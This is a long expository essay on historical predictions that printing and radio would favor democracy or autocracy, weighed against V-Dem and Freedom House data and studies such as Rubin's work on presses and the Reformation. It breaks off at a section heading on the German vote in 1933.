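# Predictions that new technologies favor democracy or autocracy, and how they turned out

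## What it means for a technology to favor democracy or autocracy

Since at least 1641, writers have predicted that a new technology would by its nature free ordinary people or help rulers control them. They have made such predictions about the printing press, radio, television, computers, the internet, social media and artificial intelligence. A directional claim is a claim that a technology pushes politics toward democracy or autocracy. Many directional claims rest on technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill produces a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, treats this remark as the start of the modern debate.

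Checking a prediction that a technology will favor democracy or autocracy requires a definition of democracy, a way to distinguish kinds of claims, and a method for separating the technology's effects from what would have happened without it.

### Measuring democracy and autocracy

The V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, is one of two organizations that supply most of the numbers in this report. Its annual *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues 2026) defines a country as an electoral democracy if elections are free, fair and recurring, the winners actually govern, all adults can vote, parties can form and compete, and speech, media and civil society are free enough to make the contest reasonably level. A liberal democracy must also have courts and a legislature that can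 check the executive, and a rule of law that protects civil liberties equally. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index combines both sets of conditions and scores each country from 0 to 1.

A companion measure sorts countries into four regime types: closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough fairness or freedom of expression and association for them to count as democratic. A country can become much more or less democratic without changing type. Nord and colleagues call an opening inside an autocracy "liberalization" and a decline inside a democracy "backsliding", and point out that neither has to end in a change of type.

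Freedom House, an American nonprofit, scores something slightly different: the rights people enjoy in practice, whoever threatens them, including armed groups outside the state. Its analysts give each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions, for a maximum of 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties (Freedom House, 2026). The two totals are weighted equally to determine whether a country is Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Freedom House acknowledges that some subjectivity is unavoidable. It also labels some countries "electoral democracies", a less demanding standard than "Free", which 106 of 195 countries met in 2025 (Democracy Without Borders, 2026). V-Dem counts only 87 democracies, in a somewhat shorter list of countries. Freedom House rates India Partly Free, while V-Dem classifies it as an electoral autocracy.

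V-Dem and Freedom House both record a long decline in democracy. V-Dem counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, with 74 percent of the world's people living in the autocracies. Because some countries are close to the dividing line, the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) found that freedom declined in 54 countries and improved in 35 in 2025, the twentieth consecutive year in which more countries declined than improved. Still, by V-Dem's count there were only 36 democracies fifty years ago.

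Estimates of how far democracy has declined worldwide depend on whether countries or people are weighted equally. V-Dem's index is back to its 1995 level if every country counts the same, and to its 1978 level if every person does. Nord and colleagues prefer to weight by population because gains in small countries do not make up for losses in large ones. That is defensible, but it lets one large country shift the global average. According to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), 21 percent of people live in Free countries, down from 46 percent two decades ago. India, with more than a sixth of the world's population, accounts for most of that drop because Freedom House moved it from Free to Partly Free in 2020.

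The fall in world average democracy scores as smartphones spread is poor evidence that smartphones caused it. By V-Dem's count, the number of countries becoming more democratic peaked at 73 in 1992, when hardly anyone outside universities had used the web, so the slowdown began before the technology that people now blame for it. Freedom House attributes the largest declines of the past twenty years to armed conflicts, coups, the erosion of democratic institutions and crackdowns by authoritarian leaders. A new technology might have contributed to any of these, but we can't tell from a falling world average whether it did.

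### Inherent, conditional and neutral-tool claims

Suppose a company starts to sell a very cheap satellite phone. Three commentators discuss what it will do to politics.

One prediction is that no government can cut these phones off, so dictatorships that let them in will fall. This is an inherent claim because it ties the effect to the technology itself, whoever controls it. If a dictator hands out the phones, listens to the calls and grows stronger, that is strong evidence against the claim.

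Another forecaster says, "The phones will strengthen the opposition wherever private firms run the network and the police cannot get the call records." This is a conditional claim, meaning it applies only under the stated conditions. If a dictator runs the network and the opposition gains no strength, the claim is not refuted, because its conditions were not met. Conditional claims are therefore easier to defend, but also easier to abuse, because a forecaster who adds a new condition after every failure can never be wrong. The conditions have to be written down before the outcome is known.

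The last commentator says, "A phone is a phone. It will help whoever uses it better." This is a neutral-tool claim. It implies that the phone itself favors neither side, so researchers should study its users. Evidence could also count against this claim. If phones weakened ruling parties nearly everywhere, whether rich or poor, skilled or clumsy, it would be hard to maintain that only the users mattered.

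### Winner, Mumford and Dafoe

The political theorist Langdon Winner made the best-known case against the neutral-tool view in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner grants that people shape technology and calls the opposite view naive, but he argues that a device can settle a political question before anyone uses it. In the 1880s the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on pneumatic molding machines for a Chicago foundry. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and McCormick abandoned them after three years. By then they had served their purpose, which was to let unskilled men replace the skilled molders who had organized the union.

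Nobody need intend the result. When growers in California adopted a mechanical tomato harvester costing more than $50,000, the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and Winner knows of no one who thinks it was a plot. (Winner's most famous example, low bridges that the planner Robert Moses supposedly built to keep buses and their poorer passengers away from a Long Island beach, is shakier. The sociologist Bernward Joerges challenged it in 1999. The argument can do without it.)

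In all these cases someone could have chosen a different design. Winner then considers a stronger idea, that some technologies are "inherently political" and leave no such choice. He makes two distinctions here that help in judging any forecast.

A technology may require a kind of authority or only be strongly compatible with it. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that a cotton mill requires obedience because the work must follow the steam engine, whether capitalists or workers own the mill. Advocates of solar power made the weaker claim that small, scattered panels suit a society of self-governing communities.

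The other distinction is between conditions inside the technical system and conditions in the society around it. Winner's clearest example is the atom bomb. Any state that has one must keep it under a strict chain of command, so the organization that handles the bomb will be authoritarian, but the country can still be a democracy. Winner thinks democracies with bombs must work to keep that organization's habits out of public life. Winner had the same fear about plutonium as a reactor fuel, because once thieves could steal it, the case for wiretaps, informers and background checks on ordinary citizens would look compelling.

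Many bold predictions go wrong by assuming that if the people who run a technology must take orders, the whole country will too. Winner's own account is also open to dispute, because "requires" there means practical rather than logical necessity, and Winner admits that judging what is practically necessary is not purely a matter of evidence. Some factories in Sweden and Yugoslavia gave workers much more say than the usual theory allowed, but whether they refute the theory depends on how much efficiency a society is willing to give up. Winner concludes that some technologies are flexible, others are not, and one system can have parts of each kind. Winner sided with the skeptics on solar power, and expected the outcome to depend on the particular hardware and the institutions built around it.

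Winner was partly responding to the historian Lewis Mumford, whose *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) divided the history of technology in two. Democratic technics is small-scale production that relies on human skill and is directed by the craftsman or farmer, even when machines help. It is weak but durable. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organized thousands of people into labor gangs, armies and bureaucracies. It is immensely powerful but unstable, because for most of history the people in it could disobey. Mumford thought automation was removing that weakness. He argued that free people accept the system because of a "magnificent bribe", in which everyone gets food, transport, entertainment and medical care in quantities once out of reach, provided they take what the system offers and ask for nothing else.

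Mumford wrote that his essay was a warning, not a prediction that modern technology would end democracy, and that the danger did not come from any particular invention. The essay is therefore little help in deciding whether radio or the internet favors one kind of regime over another. It does give a reason to consider scale and who directs the work before considering the device itself. It also describes a loss that V-Dem and Freedom House might not record, since a country could keep clean elections while its citizens lost control of everything else.

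Neither Winner nor Mumford says much about why a society could not simply refuse a technology it disliked. In a qualified defense of determinism in 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe attributed this to military and economic competition. Suppose one of two rival states bans railways because they would upset its landlords, while the other builds them, moves its troops and grain faster, and gets richer. In time the first state copies its rival or loses to it. People still make choices, but competition determines which choices last. So determinists may be right about rival states over a century, even if historians who stress local choice are right about one town over a decade.

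This kind of selection favors whatever makes states strong or rich. It favors free societies only if they happen to use the technology better, which nothing guarantees. The same pressure underlies the dictator's dilemma, the supposed choice between admitting information technology and losing control, or barring it and losing growth. The argument is much weaker where competition is weak or where rulers can get the growth without losing control.

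### What makes a prediction scorable

In 1977 the environmentalist Denis Hayes wrote, in a passage Winner quotes, that more nuclear power plants "must lead society toward authoritarianism".

France now gets around two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors and recycles plutonium. Nord and colleagues class it as a liberal democracy, though one close enough to the threshold that it might belong a category lower. Hayes's prediction gives only a direction of change, so a defender can always reconcile it with apparent counterevidence like this. They could say that the slide takes longer than fifty years, that Hayes meant the police and not elections, or that France would have been freer without its reactors.

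A prediction that someone can score needs five things:

- a direction, toward democracy or toward autocracy;
- a date by which the change should show;
- a place, or a class of places;
- a measure, such as V-Dem's index;
- a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

Hayes could have written that by 2000, countries getting more than half their electricity from reactors would score at least 0.1 lower on V-Dem's scale than similar countries without them. V-Dem's researchers use a cumulative change of 0.1 on their electoral index as the threshold for a real shift in a country's regime. A forecast that specific could have been proved wrong. Few forecasters have written this way, so scoring an old forecast usually means filling in the missing parts. That requires reading the forecast charitably and saying which parts are guesses. Anyone predicting the effects of the next technology must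 also choose which past cases count as similar, a group forecasters call a reference class.

The comparison is the hardest of the five to supply. Countries that adopt a technology early tend to be richer, better educated and more open already. If they are also more democratic ten years later, the technology may not be the cause.

### Natural experiments and instrumental variables

Researchers get around this problem with natural experiments, which use accidents that gave a technology to some people and not others. Suppose a ruling party puts a radio transmitter on a plain, and a ridge happens to block the signal to half the villages nearby. If the villages on both sides of the ridge were alike before the broadcasts, the blocked ones show roughly how the others would have voted without radio.

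Say the ruling party wins 56 percent of the vote where the radio signal arrives and 52 percent where it does not. The difference is 4 percentage points, though going from 52 to 56 is a rise of nearly 8 percent. A careful researcher would also compare the party's share in the two areas at the election before the transmitter went up. If it was already 1 point higher in the area the signal later reached, the better estimate of radio's effect is 3 points.

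Not everyone who can receive a broadcast listens to it. Suppose that 30 percent of adults listen in villages with a signal, against 10 percent in the blocked villages, who pick up the station on trips to town. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would be misleading because the party's supporters are the most likely to tune in. The researcher instead uses the ridge as an *instrumental variable*, something that changes who listens but doesn't affect the vote in any other way. The signal raised listening by 20 percentage points and, by the simple comparison of villages, the party's vote by 4 points. Dividing 4 by 0.20 gives 20, so radio raised support for the party by about 20 points among people who listened only because the signal reached them. If the ridge also blocked the road and kept out the opposition's canvassers, this method would wrongly attribute the effect of their absence to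 radio.

These designs are the best evidence available on most of the technologies in question, but they compare places within one country, so they miss anything that affects the whole country equally. For example, if the ruling party, pleased with its radio results, closes the opposition's newspapers nationwide, the villages on both sides of the ridge lose them equally and the estimate stays at 4 points.

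A technology can change how people vote without changing the type of regime. A broadcast that gives a party four extra points might only enlarge a comfortable win. It might also tip a close election and change the government, but if the next election is just as free, the country is as democratic as before. The regime changes when the winners make sure they can't lose later elections, and whether they can do that depends on courts, armies, parties and the police at least as much as on the broadcast.

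Large protests do not necessarily make a country more democratic. Georgians held large antigovernment demonstrations throughout 2025, but Freedom House lowered the country's score by 4 points as police used disproportionate force and the ruling party tightened the law against its opponents. Serbia had widespread student-led protests and lost 3 points after the authorities withheld pay from teachers who joined in. Protesters in Bulgaria brought down a government at the end of the year, but the country was already a democracy and remained one. Its score also fell by 3 points, largely because of vote buying and fraud in the election that had put that government in office.

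## Printing and the prediction that it would end oppression

In the autumn of 1641, as the English Parliament and Charles I moved towards civil war, a pamphlet called *A Description of the Famous Kingdome of Macaria* went on sale in London. It appeared under the name of the reformer Samuel Hartlib, but scholars attribute it to Gabriel Plattes, a writer on farming. In it, a Traveller describes a perfectly governed kingdom to a Scholar and hopes England will copy its laws. The Scholar objects that many clergymen expect no such reform before the Day of Judgement. The Traveller replies that Scripture promises it sooner, and that natural causes will help. He predicts that printing will spread so much knowledge that the common people, once they know their rights, "will not be governed by way of oppression", and that every kingdom will gradually come to resemble Macaria.

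This is an inherent claim, because Plattes attached no conditions about who owns the presses or what they print. He gave a direction, a mechanism and a place (everywhere), but no date or measure. His ideal country, Macaria, has a king, and a great council that meets briefly once a year and hears complaints only against ministers, judges and officers. Its law imposes death on any clergyman who publishes a new opinion to the common people, although he may argue for it before the council. Plattes evidently did not regard such executions as oppression. V-Dem would not call Macaria a democracy, so a charitable test is whether printing made it harder for rulers to govern without consent.

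### Condorcet's argument

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and politician, made much the same prediction and gave far more argument for it. He wrote *Outlines of an historical view of the progress of the human mind* after a revolutionary faction had proscribed him, and it came out in 1795, the year after his death. He begins his chapter on printing by arguing that a press makes any number of copies cheaply, so anyone who can read can obtain books, and people who can obtain books have a reason to learn to read.

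Condorcet argued that cheap copies then created a public opinion. Before printing, only a few people read any given work. With printing, everyone who shared a language could read it at almost the same moment, and people who lived far apart could reach the same view for the same reasons. He compared this public opinion to a court that no ruler controls and from which it is hard to hide anything. He thought print stirred the passions less than speeches did and appealed more to reason, which gave truth the advantage.

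He therefore expected printing to weaken false beliefs. Critics would attack each new mistake in print before it could become established. Older superstitions, which people absorb in childhood, would also weaken, though more slowly, because nobody could stop people from discussing them anymore.

Condorcet next considered how a despot might respond. The despot could take over the schools and dictate what they teach, but people also learn from books, alone and in silence, and a censor would have to succeed everywhere to corrupt the books. Condorcet thought that "a single corner of the earth" where people could print freely was all the protection they needed. He expected some copies to get past the censors, and he thought a censor who caught the openly dangerous books would miss innocent-looking ones whose arguments led to the same conclusions.

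The claim about a single free corner is definite enough to check against history, but other parts of the book are harder to test. In the introduction, Condorcet says that knowledge and liberty will become inseparable once knowledge has reached a certain level in many nations at once and spread through the whole of a great people. He never says what level, so a defender can answer any example of tyranny by saying that the world has not reached it yet. He also admits that kings stopped the Reformation in much of Europe, and that the reformers persecuted their own dissenters.

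### Printing presses and the Reformation

Books did become cheap. Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold, writing for the London School of Economics, found that prices fell by 1.7 percent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, after adjusting for differences in content and format. At that rate, prices fall by about four-fifths in a hundred years.

The best-studied political effect of those cheap books is the Protestant Reformation. Martin Luther's first 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Reformers wrote pamphlets of around eight pages, short enough to hide and easy to read aloud to people who could not read. But this does not show that the press caused towns to turn Protestant, because large, literate towns attracted printers and might have welcomed Luther anyway.

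*Printing and Protestants*, by the economist Jared Rubin (2014), tested whether printing helped spread the Reformation. Rubin collected data on which European cities had a press by 1500 and which were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. He used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, as an instrumental variable, on the assumption that distance affected a city's religion only through printing. The early printers were Gutenberg's apprentices and partners, and they kept the recipe for casting metal type secret, so printing spread outward from Mainz in rough circles. Rubin also controlled for population, universities, bishops, trade links and the distance to Wittenberg and Zürich, where Luther and Huldrych Zwingli preached. He concluded that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600.

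In the working paper, Rubin (2012), the effect fell from 52.1 points in 1530 to 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. Rubin suggests that early presses mattered most while the new ideas were first spreading, and that politics, the Catholic revival and the arrival of presses in other cities mattered more later.

These effects are very large, and they depend heavily on the instrument. Without it, Rubin found no significant effect in 1530 and an effect of only 11 points in 1600. His explanation, which is plausible, is that the Church was one of the biggest early customers for printing, so presses clustered where the clergy were strongest, and a simple comparison hides their effect. However, when he used a different statistical method with the same instrument, the estimate for 1600 was slightly negative and no longer significant. The evidence that presses helped start the Reformation is much stronger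 than the evidence that they determined where it lasted.

The study also leaves out England, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy and Scandinavia, because Rubin's method needs cities within a country to differ in religion, and theirs did not. His estimates come mostly from the Holy Roman Empire, the loose federation of territories centred on Germany, so they cannot show whether printing helped the English and the Dutch to restrain their kings.

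Sometimes rulers, not the common people, chose whether to adopt Protestantism. In *Adopting a new religion* (2012), the economist Davide Cantoni studied when German territories introduced the Reformation and found that it spread from neighbour to neighbour. Nobody knew whether the emperor would tolerate Protestantism, so a lord ran less risk in converting after a strong neighbour had done so. Cantoni concluded that the calculations of local lords mattered more than the supply of preachers or of knowledge about the new creed. Plattes had supposed that knowledge would reach subjects and lead them to disobey, but in many German territories it reached princes who saw an opportunity in the new religion.

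*Religious Competition and Reallocation*, by Cantoni, Dittmar and Noam Yuchtman, describes how princes gained from the Reformation. Churches had given rulers legitimacy in return for control over resources. Once rulers could choose between two churches, they could negotiate better terms, and secular authorities acquired enormous wealth from the Church. Printing may well have helped to break the Church's authority while enriching secular rulers.

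### Competition among printers

Rubin's data show only whether a city had a press. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, studied how many printing firms European cities had from 1454 to 1600 and what those firms printed. According to Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019), they gathered records of every known book and pamphlet from those years, more than 295,000 publications in some 200 cities. Titles were long and descriptive, so they could use the wording to classify religious works as more Protestant or more Catholic.

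Cities with lively debate might attract more printers, so simply counting firms could give misleading results. To avoid this problem, Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers. A printer's death had no obvious connection to local opinion about the Pope, but it could break up an agreement among the city's printers and let competitors in.

One study found that when one more printing firm entered a city, book prices there fell by 25 percent. Cities where several printers were already competing just before 1517 went on to print more Protestant material, and the cities where Protestant ideas spread most were more likely to pass laws providing for public schooling and welfare. Since the technology was the same in all these cities, the results support the claim that printing spread dissent where printers had rivals and did so much less where one firm had a monopoly. This is the best evidence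 in the literature that the press changed public institutions, but those institutions were town schools and poor relief, which an unelected council could provide as well as an elected one.

### Parliaments after Gutenberg

If printing made oppression harder, rulers should have found it harder to govern without parliaments. *The Rise and Decline of European Parliaments, 1188-1789* (van Zanden, Buringh and Bosker, 2010) provides an index that can be used to test this. For about thirty countries and regions, it gives the number of years in each century in which a parliament met, from 0 to 100. A body counts as a parliament only if it included representatives of the towns as well as the Church and the nobles.

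| Country or region | 15th century | 16th | 17th | 18th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 20 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| England | 67 | 59 | 73 | 100 |
| Switzerland | 50 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Sweden | 0 | 19 | 35 | 33 |
| Castile and León | 52 | 66 | 48 | 7 |
| Portugal | 47 | 12 | 14 | 0 |
| France (national only) | 19 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Poland | 90 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all regions | 28 | 36 | 30 | 24 |

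The average rose in the first full century of printing, then fell for two hundred years to below where it had started. Most of the fall was in southern and central Europe, while the figures for the Netherlands and England rose. By 1480, as Rubin notes, printers were at work almost everywhere in western Europe, so the presence of presses alone cannot explain the difference.

Van Zanden and colleagues explain the decline of parliaments without mentioning printing. States grew larger, and kings acquired their own professional armies and tax officials, so they no longer had to ask the towns and nobles for money. In 1439 the French crown introduced a tax that needed no consent from the Estates General, the national parliament. Silver from the Americas gave the kings of Spain income that needed no parliament's consent, and tolls on shipping did the same for the king of Denmark, whose parliament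 disappeared in 1660 although the country was Lutheran.

In the sixteenth century, the areas that are now Belgium and the Netherlands both had busy printers, and both scored 80. Spanish troops reconquered the Belgian area in the 1580s and 1590s. In the next century its score fell to 10, while the Dutch area's rose to 100.

The index is rough, as its creators say, because it counts meetings and ignores what they achieved. The Reichstag, the assembly of the Holy Roman Empire, rose from 8 to 90 over the four centuries, while the parliaments of Bavaria and Brandenburg, inside the Empire, fell to zero. Still, a parliament that never meets cannot restrain anyone, and by the eighteenth century parliaments no longer met in Portugal, Poland, Denmark, Bavaria and several other places with plenty of books.

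### Licensing, and the single free corner

Printing reached England in 1476, and for most of the next two centuries the government decided what people could print. By the 1630s the Star Chamber, a royal court, allowed only four type-founders in the country. As Liberty Fund's *Milton and Freedom of Speech* describes, officers of the Stationers' Company, the printers' guild, could search houses and shops, and the Company had to find work for journeymen printers so that they would not print in secret.

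Printing grew rapidly after Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, the year of *Macaria*. In his essay *The printing explosion 1640-1660*, the historian Christopher Hill measured the growth using the collection of George Thomason, a bookseller who tried to buy everything that came out. Thomason made 22 purchases in 1640 and more than 2,000 in 1642. About 20,000 books and pamphlets followed by 1660, most of them by people without a classical education.

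For a while, Plattes's prediction seemed to come true. People said that John Lilburne, a leader of the radical Levellers, carried the Bible in one hand and Sir Edward Coke's law books in the other. The Levellers worked out democratic and republican theories, and Gerrard Winstanley's Diggers worked out a communist one. Self-taught men and women read about their rights and concluded that their rulers had no claim to obedience, as Plattes had predicted in *Macaria*. But England had had printing presses for more than 160 years, and they produced this literature only after a political crisis had removed the censors.

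Censorship soon returned. In June 1643, Parliament, to which Plattes had dedicated his pamphlet, banned the printing of books without a licence and empowered its officers to break down doors and destroy unlicensed presses. John Milton argued in *Areopagitica* (1644) that the order would discourage learning and do nothing to suppress scandalous books, and that the idea had crept out of the Inquisition. Parliament ignored him. Cromwell's party enforced the rules loosely, but the restored monarchy brought back most of the old ones, and they remained until the Licensing Act lapsed in 1695.

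The wording of the 1643 order partly supports Condorcet's view that some printing would always escape the censors. Parliament complained that its earlier orders had had "little or no effect" because so many people had set up private presses that nobody could find and punish them all. But publishers also restricted what reached print. After licensing ended in 1695, Hill notes, they brought out Milton but turned down the writings of the Levellers and Diggers as too radical.

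The Dutch Republic was a free corner of the kind Condorcet described. From the 1570s it had a parliament that met every year and some of the least controlled presses in Europe. According to Hill, the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein thought that modern science survived the repressive later seventeenth century only because the press was free in England and the Netherlands. Condorcet's claim about a single free corner therefore holds up fairly well for ideas, but much worse for government. France was a few days' travel away, yet its national parliament did not meet between 1614 and 1789. Books were heavy and expensive to move overland, so during the Reformation, as Rubin explains, a work usually spread by being reprinted in the next town, which required a willing printer there. A ruler who controlled the local printers could therefore limit a work's spread without stopping every copy at the border.

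### Rulers who printed

Condorcet believed that priests and kings would have suppressed printing from the start if they had understood it. But the Church was among its best early customers. It ordered indulgences, papal bulls, prayer books and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and several monasteries invited printers in. Cologne was one of the largest printing centres in Germany and stayed Catholic. When Luther began to write for lay readers in German, Catholic cities competed for the same readers. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023), in *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, found that religious printing in the vernacular rose sharply after 1517 in Catholic cities too, though less than in Protestant ones.

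East Asia has a much longer history of printing. Chinese printers were using carved wooden blocks by the ninth century, and Koreans cast metal type before Gutenberg did. Both governments printed the Confucian classics that candidates for office had to master, so the technology that spread dissent in Saxony also helped to train officials who thought alike. China remained an empire until 1912, more than a thousand years after its printers began using woodblocks, and Korea had a monarchy until Japan annexed it in 1910. Neither case fits the idea that printing inherently weakens rulers.

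The Ottoman sultans restricted printing, as Condorcet would have expected a shrewd despot to do. They let Jews and Christians in the empire print in their own scripts, but did not authorize a press for Turkish in Arabic letters until 1727, almost three centuries after Gutenberg. This showed that a government could keep most of its subjects away from a cheap, well-known technology for centuries if it was willing to go without the benefits.

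### Eisenstein and Johns

Historians disagree about how much of this to attribute to the press. Eisenstein made the strongest case for it in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes introduced new mistakes with every copy, and manuscripts were easily lost. Printers could give hundreds of scholars the same text, map or table, and the scholars could compare it with others and send in corrections for the next edition. Eisenstein thought this ability to fix, preserve and spread texts transformed religion and science. By 1500, according to figures Rubin takes from her, printers had produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than Europe's scribes had in the previous thousand years. She also argued that print weakened parish bonds and let people silently support causes whose advocates lived far away, which is close to Condorcet's account of public opinion.

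Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), a study centred on early modern London. Printers there pirated, altered and misattributed books, so buyers often had no good reason to trust the text. Readers came to rely on print only after guilds, booksellers and authors had spent generations developing ways to vouch for it. On this view, people made print reliable, and they might have used the press differently. Johns also showed that people kept copying texts by hand for well over a century after Gutenberg.

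Rubin grants the point about scribes but thinks it makes no difference to the Reformation, which depended on how fast a press could turn out pamphlets. That seems right for Luther, but Johns's argument is a stronger objection to Condorcet, who needed print to favour truth as well as to be fast. If readers cannot tell a sound edition from a forged one, critics will have trouble stopping errors before they spread. English readers of the 1640s, with thousands of uncensored pamphlets to choose from, split into Baptists, Quakers, Ranters, Muggletonians and others, and public opinion never settled which of them was right.

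### Whether a 350-year lag would count

Because the original prediction gave no date, a defender of Plattes or Condorcet who argues that it needed more time can choose both the starting point and the lag, and some important revolution will usually fall close to the result. A lag of 350 years, for example, seems to work from two starting points. Counted from Gutenberg's press of about 1450, it ends in 1800, just after the American and French revolutions. If the count starts with *Macaria* instead, it ends in 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved, one year before V-Dem's count of countries becoming more democratic peaked.

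The long delay also makes it hard to isolate the effect of printing. Between 1450 and 1800 Europe acquired ocean trade, standing armies and modern science, and by 1991 it also had factories and mass schooling and had fought two world wars. Nearly every country had presses by then, so there was no group without them for comparison.

A slow effect of printing can still be tested by checking the steps in between, and the evidence suggests one possible chain. Early presses made cities more likely to turn Protestant. Protestant countries were then more likely to keep their parliaments. Van Zanden and colleagues found a correlation between Protestantism and their index of 0.30 in the sixteenth century, 0.51 in the seventeenth and 0.59 in the eighteenth. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match.) The fifteenth-century index did not predict which countries would later become Protestant,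 so the link probably does not exist only because countries with strong parliaments chose the new religion. Countries whose parliaments had met often before 1800 in turn tended to be more democratic afterwards, with a correlation of 0.73 in 1820 and 0.57 in 1910.

Each link is weaker than it looks. The effect Rubin found shrank by almost half in seventy years. The later links are correlations across at most 30 countries, and France, which hardly had a national parliament before 1789, became far more democratic than one would expect from its history. Even if every link held, the chain would support a narrower prediction than Plattes made, that printing helped representative government in places where a religious movement used it and the local ruler either joined the movement or lost to it.

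The lag theory also implies that countries that got the press early would become democratic early. Spain had printers some 250 years before the Ottoman government authorized printing in Turkish. But Turkish voters removed their government in a competitive election in 1950, while Spain remained a dictatorship for another quarter of a century.

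## Radio, called democratic and authoritarian by nature

Radio's effects are easier to judge than printing's because radio spread within a generation. Regular broadcasting began around 1920, and by 1940 most American and British households owned a set. Engineers can also work out where a transmitter's signal reached, so researchers can compare places that could hear a station with places that couldn't.

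### Opposite claims about one device

Guglielmo Marconi, the Italian inventor who built the first successful wireless business, told an American magazine in 1912 that wireless would make war impossible by making it ridiculous. He was already supplying equipment to navies. The First World War began two years later, and both sides used wireless to direct their ships. Marconi gave no date for his prediction, but the war still counts against it.

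The psychologists Hadley Cantril and Gordon Allport gave a fuller argument in *The Psychology of Radio* (1935). Because a broadcast reaches rich and poor, in the country and the city, at the same moment and on the same terms, they expected radio to weaken barriers of class and region and make listeners more aware of being equals. They also thought radio by nature made people think and feel alike. A dictator would want that effect at least as much as a democrat would.

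Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, opened the Berlin radio exhibition in August 1933 with a speech describing radio as the successor to the press, the great power of the previous century. He said the Nazis could not have taken power, or used it as they had, without radio and the aeroplane. Elsewhere he called radio "the most important instrument of mass influence that exists anywhere", as quoted in *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014).

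Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, German philosophers who had fled to the United States, agreed with Goebbels that radio was powerful, but they feared it. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which they finished in 1944, they contrasted it with the telephone, which lets both people talk. Radio has everyone listen to the same programmes, and they thought it tends by nature to make the speaker's word absolute. They thought it had done for the Nazis what the printing press did for the Reformation. They also criticized American radio, which was free to listeners and so seemed to them to have a false air of impartiality.

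All four writers started from the fact that in broadcasting one person speaks and millions listen at once. Cantril and Allport stressed that the listeners are equal to each other, while Adorno and Horkheimer stressed that none of them is equal to the speaker. Both observations are correct, but we can't predict what will happen to a government from either without knowing who picks the speaker and whether listeners can tune in to a rival.

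### Brecht's two-way radio

In a 1932 essay, the German playwright Bertolt Brecht proposed turning radio from a system for distributing programmes into one for communicating, in which listeners could also transmit. Radio would then connect people instead of isolating them. He didn't expect the existing social order to permit this change.

Radio waves could carry messages in both directions, and amateurs had been talking to each other by wireless since before the First World War. Many early receivers even transmitted by accident. If the owner turned the amplification up too far, the set sent out its own signal, and the neighbours heard a howl on their own sets. Manufacturers and regulators treated this as a fault to design out. Most families eventually bought sets with a dial and a volume knob but no microphone, so they could only listen.

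Governments also restricted radio through licensing. From 1912, American law required a licence to transmit and confined most amateurs to short wavelengths that experts then considered nearly useless. In Germany, a household needed a licence even to own a receiver, and the authorities turned down workers' radio clubs that wanted their own station.

Governments had a good reason to ration transmitters. The American broadcast band of the period had room for only about a hundred channels, and nearby stations on the same channel interfere with each other. When a court ruled in 1926 that the US government had no power to assign frequencies, hundreds of stations started up or changed channel, and reception collapsed in many cities. So Brecht's proposal, taken literally, would have failed on the broadcast band. A more modest version worked in the Netherlands, which divided its airtime among associations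 of Catholics, Protestants, socialists and general listeners. This gave most organized groups a voice, though not most individuals. Because channels were scarce, somebody had to choose the speakers, but each country could decide who did.

### Who controlled broadcasting in the 1930s

| | United States | Britain | Germany from 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the stations | Private companies, many of them affiliated with the NBC or CBS networks | The BBC, a public corporation with a monopoly | The state, under Goebbels's ministry |
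| Who paid | Advertisers | Households, through an annual licence fee | Households, through a monthly licence fee |
| Who chose the speakers | Station owners and sponsors | BBC managers, with ministers leaning on them | The ministry |
| What the government's opponents could expect | Airtime, if a station would sell it | Some party broadcasts by agreement | Nothing |

The American and British systems both had serious faults. The US Communications Act of 1934 barred the regulator from censoring programmes and required a station that gave or sold time to one candidate to offer the same to that candidate's rivals, but when stations sold time, a rival without money gained little from the right to buy it. In Britain, the BBC refused to let the leader of the Labour Party speak during the General Strike of 1926, and in the 1930s it seldom let Winston Churchill broadcast, who disagreed with his own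 party's leaders over India and later over Hitler.

British and German radio were both monopolies funded by licence fees, but a new government could replace the people in charge more easily in Germany. The BBC had a royal charter and its own governors. In Germany the Post Office already held a controlling stake in the regional broadcasting companies, and in 1932 the conservative government of Franz von Papen brought the whole system under state control. Ministers of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, had favoured central control partly to keep extremists off the air. Because the state already controlled the stations, Hitler did not have to seize any to address the nation by radio two days after he became chancellor on 30 January 1933.

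The Nazis then encouraged manufacturers to sell a cheap set, the *Volksempfänger* or "people's receiver", for 76 marks. It was not very sensitive, but with a decent aerial it could pick up foreign stations at night. The government evidently knew this, because it made listening to foreign stations a crime on the first day of the war.

### The German vote before and after January 1933

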